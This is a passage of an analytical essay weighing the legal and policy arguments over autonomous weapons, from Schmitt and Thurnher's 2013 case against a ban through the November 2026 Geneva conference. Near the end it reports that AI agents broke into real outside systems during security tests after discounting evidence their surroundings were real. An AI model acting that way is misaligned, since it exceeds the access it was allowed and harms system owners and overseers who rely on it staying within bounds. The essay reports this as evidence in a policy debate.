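In *Beyond the Ban* (2022), Trabucco and the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller propose a more systematic comparison, which breaks each legal duty into cognitive tasks and compares soldiers and machines on each one. In one of their scenarios, women are cutting grass with metal sickles where enemy forces have attacked before. A soldier or machine has to recognise civilian clothes, notice the absence of military insignia, and tell grass-cutting from digging defences and sickles from rifles. Stress, heat and lack of sleep make people worse at this, and experiments found that people holding guns are more likely to see guns in other people's hands. Trabucco and Heller report that misidentification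 caused nearly half of the civilian casualties in Afghanistan. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire accounted for 27 of the 35 American armoured vehicles destroyed. They acknowledge that, without more research, nobody can say conclusively whether machines would do better.

Human Rights Watch thinks such comparisons leave out compassion. It cites interviews by the US Army historian S.L.A. Marshall, who reported that only 15 to 20 per cent of American troops in the Second World War usually fired at the enemy. It infers that soldiers must be even more reluctant to kill civilians, though the evidence concerns enemy combatants, whom the law allows soldiers to shoot. Schmitt and Thurnher answer that emotions also drive atrocities, and name Rwanda and Darfur. Emotions can indeed both restrain soldiers and lead them to commit atrocities. Human Rights Watch concedes that the law does not require compassion,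 so a machine without it could still comply. But Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) argue in *Programmed to Obey* that strict compliance could itself put autonomous weapons at odds with the law's humanitarian ethos.

Heller returned to the human side of the comparison in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), and the *Harvard National Security Journal* published an exchange about it in 2025. In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), Schwarz and Renic ask whether programming a weapon in advance is "really the same" as deciding to kill in the moment. They argue that a soldier who fires without knowing exactly who is there still understands what killing a person means, and that no machine does. They also want critics and defenders to compare soldiers with the systems that armies actually have, which may rely on poor data.

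Heller, in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), replies that an army may use an autonomous weapon in a given situation only if the weapon can follow the law there at least as well as human soldiers, and that the state must prove that it can. He expects weapons to meet this standard fairly soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close urban fighting. He sees no moral case for preferring soldiers if machines would kill fewer civilians. He also argues that the law mostly relies on visible facts, such as a uniform or raised hands, which a machine can learn to recognise.

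Schmitt and Thurnher defend autonomous weapons by saying that the machine need not make the legal judgment because a human already has. Heller's defence is that many legal judgments are simple enough for a machine to make. His examples are either-or questions, such as whether someone is a combatant or a civilian, or is fighting or surrendering. For proportionality, which is not an either-or question, the tank example remains the better answer.

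### After dramatic improvements in AI

Schmitt and Thurnher promised that humans would make these judgments unless AI improved dramatically. They were inconsistent about whether it would, since early in the article they predict autonomous weapons with "human-like cognitive abilities". AI has since improved dramatically, so their promise no longer holds. A commander might now be tempted to let the weapon work out what each tank is worth.

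Schmitt and Thurnher do not say whether a machine could lawfully make legal judgments itself. Their view that a machine need only be as reasonable as a person suggests that it could. Heller's test would also permit this if the state could prove that the machine judged at least as well as soldiers. Asaro would forbid it however well the machine performed, so better AI does not affect his argument, though it does weaken the claim that machines will never be able to make such judgments.

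General progress is also only indirect evidence about a particular weapon. In *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative* (2025), the legal scholar Marta Bo challenges the claim that autonomous weapons will be far more accurate than people. Heller quotes her warning that an accuracy rate measured on sample data may not hold in new circumstances. He responds that soldiers' training has the same limits, because they cannot practise under a realistic fear of death.

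The earlier-judgment argument requires the commander to understand the values inside the weapon, which may become harder as the technology advances. In the tank example, somebody entered the value as a number, but a system that has learned from data how to weigh civilian harm may contain no such number. Maoz (2026), in *Why Having 'Humans in the Loop' in an AI War is an Illusion*, objects that people do not really understand AI's inner workings. Commanders do not need to understand every component of a weapon if tests show how it behaves in the conditions they face, and engineers can still impose a fixed limit on a system that learns. Without such tests or limits, though, a commander could not know what judgment the launch order carried out.

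AI can also weaken human judgment while a person stays in the loop. Schwarz and Renic describe Project Maven, an American targeting programme in which people approve as many as 80 software-suggested targets an hour, which leaves 45 seconds for each. Asaro warned in 2012 that a person who approves a list of targets on a screen without enough time or information may be no better than an automaton. Bo therefore thinks the important question is how armies combine people and machines.

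Heller accepts that people trust machines too readily, but says this does harm only when the machine's recommendations are inaccurate, and that when they are accurate, the danger is a human overriding them. This is a reasonable answer when the question is whether an object is a tank, since someone can check. It helps much less in deciding how many civilian deaths destroying the tank would justify, because there is no correct figure against which to measure the machine's accuracy.

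## Does existing law make a ban unnecessary?

Schmitt and Thurnher could be wrong to oppose a ban even if autonomous weapons are lawful today. Human Rights Watch points out that states have used treaties to ban antipersonnel mines, cluster munitions, blinding lasers, and chemical and biological weapons.

Schmitt and Thurnher call an outright ban "insupportable as a matter of law, policy, and operational good sense". Including law in that list confuses the issue, because on their own account the rules of war are balances that states strike between military necessity and humanity. States can agree on a new balance, so the argument against a ban has to rest on policy. Schmitt and Thurnher maintain that a ban would be premature, that it would give up a military advantage, that it might leave commanders with weapons that harm more civilians, and that states would not want it.

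### Too early or too late

In 2013 nobody knew what autonomous weapons would be able to do, and Schmitt and Thurnher thought it irresponsible to ban them based on guesses. They cited the International Committee of the Red Cross, which in 2011 had advised taking time to study the legal issues before drawing conclusions.

In its 2014 reply, Human Rights Watch drew the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. It argued that states are reluctant to give up a weapon once they have paid for it and their rivals have it, and that armies might find out what the software cannot handle only by using it where civilians are at risk. It borrowed the precautionary principle from environmental law. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

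The principle is hard to apply here because either banning the weapons or allowing them could do harm. If machines turned out to recognise civilians better than soldiers do, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths. States could lift a ban later more easily than they could recover weapons that armies and arms dealers already hold. But Human Rights Watch wanted to prohibit development as well as use, which would stop the tests that might justify lifting the ban.

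The military advantages Schmitt and Thurnher had in mind were resistance to jamming, smaller crews and speed. By one estimate, a single remotely piloted Predator drone needed at least 55 people to operate it. Human Rights Watch answered that such drones already keep soldiers out of danger while a person decides whether to fire. That reply addresses soldiers' safety but not jamming. Human Rights Watch treated speed as a danger. If machines fight faster than people can follow, a clash could escalate before anyone could stop it, and each state would automate for fear of the others.

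This is a better argument for a treaty than for restraint by one country. A fast army has an advantage only over a slower one, so if every major army gave up the weapons, none would fall behind. Schmitt and Thurnher write about the edge that the United States and its allies need to keep, and do not consider an agreement in which rivals give up the weapons too. They could reply that rivals would cheat or refuse to join, but that serious worry concerns enforcement rather than the value of the weapons.

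The premise about civilians is harder to answer. Suppose an enemy radar stands near a village, jamming has grounded the drones, and the air defences are too strong for a piloted raid. Without an autonomous weapon, the commander may have to choose between inaccurate rockets and leaving the radar alone. Human Rights Watch doubts that machines will ever be the safer option. It adds that people across cultures find it so disturbing to let machines make life-and-death decisions that this objection should outweigh any benefit. If the machines did prove safer, holding that view would mean accepting some avoidable civilian deaths to keep a human in charge.

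### What a ban would add

The law that Schmitt and Thurnher rely on does not stop a state from making or selling a lawful weapon. Autonomous weapons could therefore spread to governments and armed groups that do not intend to use them lawfully, and Human Rights Watch wanted a treaty that would prohibit production as well as use. The risk of spread is its best argument against relying on existing law, because neither the rules on attacks nor the legal reviews of new weapons address that risk.

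Human Rights Watch also expected a ban to be clearer and easier to enforce than a set of limits. If states only barred the weapons from populated areas, they would argue over what counts as populated. Human Rights Watch thought the stigma created by a ban would influence even governments that never signed it.

The claim about enforcement is doubtful. An inspector can open a cluster munition and count the bomblets, but a supervised weapon and an unsupervised one may be the same machine with a different setting. The limits Human Rights Watch has promised would make enforcement even harder. To avoid hindering civilian technology such as self-driving cars, the ban would prohibit research only if the results were useful exclusively for fully autonomous weapons or if someone explicitly intended them for such weapons. Remotely controlled armed drones would remain legal. A state could therefore lawfully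 develop nearly everything needed for an autonomous weapon and add the rest in wartime.

Human Rights Watch asserts that stigma has an effect but does not measure it, and the record is mixed. The United States never joined the treaty on cluster munitions, and it sent them to Ukraine in 2023.

### The blinding lasers precedent

States banned blinding lasers before any army had deployed them, and Human Rights Watch cites this as proof that a preemptive ban is possible. Schmitt and Thurnher mention the case in their last footnote, as the only contemporary example. They say states gave up very little, because a laser that dazzles people temporarily can generally serve the same purpose.

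They are right that the stakes differ. A remotely piloted drone is a poor substitute for an autonomous weapon when the enemy is jamming communications, and governments probably care more about that than about legal parallels. But the protocol is narrower than the ban Human Rights Watch wanted. It covers only laser weapons designed at least partly to cause permanent blindness. States following this model closely would prohibit only the autonomous weapons that armies could most easily do without, perhaps those that hunt individual people.

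### Who answers for a mistake?

Schmitt and Thurnher also consider new law unnecessary because existing law holds people responsible for what autonomous weapons do. Someone who programs a weapon to commit war crimes is guilty of them. An operator commits the crime of indiscriminate attack by sending a weapon that cannot recognise civilians into a place where civilians and fighters mix. Commanders and civilian supervisors are liable if they knew, or should have known, of such crimes and did nothing. Schmitt and Thurnher reject the suggestion that designers might also be liable, except for those who specifically designed a system to commit a war crime.

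Human Rights Watch accepts that commanders and programmers are liable for what they intend. Its objection concerns unlawful attacks that nobody intended or foresaw. Suppose an army tests a tank-hunting weapon for a year and finds that it rarely errs. Scouts report no civilians in a valley, and a commander launches the weapon there for two hours. A family then drives three tractors into the valley. The weapon detects armour partly by its heat, and it destroys all three tractors because the sun has warmed their metal, though any soldier with binoculars would have known what they were.

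Prosecutors would have difficulty finding anyone to charge. Under Additional Protocol I, an indiscriminate attack is a war crime if the attacker acts wilfully and knows that it will cause excessive harm to civilians. The commander did not know this, and the programmers meant no harm. Commanders are also responsible for crimes by their subordinates, but this one could not have foreseen the attack and cannot punish a machine. Few victims of a war could afford to sue, and a lawsuit would probably fail because American law generally shields defence contractors. Human Rights Watch also thinks it might be unfair to blame programmers for what they could not foresee, and quotes a philosopher who compares this to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

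So if "accountable" means that someone can be punished, Schmitt and Thurnher are wrong to say that humans will always be accountable. Human error can go unpunished too, since a pilot who bombs the tractors after a reasonable mistake commits no war crime. But a soldier who could plainly see the tractors and fired anyway might stand trial, whereas nobody can be tried for the machine's equally gross error. The accountability gap is therefore limited to errors that would be inexcusable in a person but that nobody could have expected from the machine.

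The gap narrows if someone knew of the risk. Suppose a commander read test reports warning that the weapon could confuse tractors with tanks at dusk, and launched it at dusk anyway. Schmitt and Thurnher write that "any recklessness" will lead to accountability under existing law, but that depends on the court. In its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that wilfully attacking civilians includes doing so recklessly. The International Criminal Court's statute normally requires intent and knowledge, and its judges have mostly read this as excluding recklessness, so the commander might be convicted in one court and acquitted in the other. If the army investigated one such disaster, as Schmitt and Thurnher say the law requires for any possible war crime, it could hardly call the next one unforeseeable.

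Human Rights Watch proposes a treaty that would ban the weapons and make anyone who breaks the ban responsible for whatever the weapon does. States could similarly hold whoever orders a launch responsible for the attacks that follow, without banning the weapons. Punishing a commander for harm nobody could foresee would raise the same fairness problem as punishing a programmer. Compensation avoids that problem, and Additional Protocol I already makes states liable to pay it for violations. The need for accountability is therefore a good reason to improve the law, but a weaker reason to ban the weapons.

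### How the forecasts turned out

Schmitt and Thurnher's case for waiting rested partly on forecasts and claims about technology. They wrote that "no such weapons have even left the drawing board", which was doubtful even in 2013 because Israel had been producing the radar-hunting Harpy since the 1990s. They also mentioned in their own footnotes that South Korea had begun developing fully autonomous lethal ground systems to patrol its border with the North.

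Autonomous weapons exist, but later wars have produced little public evidence about how they affect civilians. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces in Libya had pursued retreating fighters with weapons that included the Turkish Kargu-2 drone, which the panel described as programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that a drone had chosen and killed anyone by itself. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, cites activists who say that armed drones able to strike independently have been used in a few conflict zones, though not widely.

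Schmitt and Thurnher also promised that robots would not "go rogue". They accepted that a weapon might malfunction or that hackers might seize it, but they dismissed machines taking on a life of their own as a Hollywood invention, citing an interview with a researcher at a US Navy laboratory. Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that its Claude AI models had broken into real outside systems during security tests, having discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. The models were software agents, not weapons, and were pursuing tasks that people had given them. But neither "malfunction" nor "tampering" describes that behaviour well, so the article's list of possible failures was incomplete.

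Schmitt and Thurnher were half right about the politics. They called an international consensus for a ban "highly implausible", and there has been none. They also thought it improbable that any state would seriously consider a ban until the weapons were better understood. But in the month the article appeared, almost 20 countries voiced concern about the weapons at the UN Human Rights Council, and some endorsed the call for moratoria. By August 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate.

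### American policy

When Schmitt and Thurnher wrote, the United States had no plans for lethal autonomous weapons except supervised ones to defend vehicles and bases. They expected the demands of combat to change this. Human Rights Watch was more hopeful and read the 2012 US directive as a de facto moratorium of up to ten years. That reading was generous, since senior officials could approve exceptions from the start.

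The 2023 version of the directive was not a ban either. The United States has mostly agreed with the article on international law. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), summarising a *Guardian* report, says the United States prefers to let each state impose its own controls in line with existing law. It adds that the Pentagon has set up a working group on autonomous weapons.

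### Geneva, November 2026

Governments discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 parties that decide by consensus. From 2023 an expert group had a mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging its nature (United Nations, 2025). Its results went to a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026, where supporters of a treaty hoped they would lead to negotiations. A coalition of 50 states, including France, Germany and Brazil, had proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, leading to a draft protocol by the end of that year.

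Halfway through the week the campaigners published their own count under the headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Their August count had included some states outside the convention, so these 98 may not all be among the 128 states in it. They were still a large majority of the governments that had taken a public position, but under the consensus rule a single objection was enough to stop them.

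The fullest account of what followed is Løvold's (2026) *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a newsletter from Lex International, which advocates for a treaty. By Løvold's account, at about 2 a.m. on Saturday delegates were considering a text to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions. The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without deciding whether it would be binding. ABC News confirms the outcome and gives 2028 as the target date.

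The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a significant step forward in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler 2026), but the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". States have made some progress by moving from listing the elements of an instrument to drafting one, but any state can still block the draft or insist that it be voluntary.

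During the week, delegates discussed one version of the instrument that would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary". This is close to what Schmitt and Thurnher argued in 2013, but it is also close to what the American government prefers, so delegates need not have had the article in mind.

A binding instrument could stop short of a total ban, and several of the governments asking for one wanted something narrower, as the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" suggests. The Red Cross, which had urged patience in 2011, recommended in its *Position on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021) that states prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot adequately predict, and those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed human supervision and limits on the type of target and the area, duration and situations of use.

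Schmitt and Thurnher's objections to an outright ban apply much less to a treaty of that kind. It could include the limits on area, and arguably on time, that they themselves required for weapons that cannot recognise civilians, and still let armies keep their radar-hunting drones. The main disagreement would be over weapons that target people, which the Red Cross would prohibit altogether but Schmitt and Thurnher would allow wherever a commander could use them lawfully.
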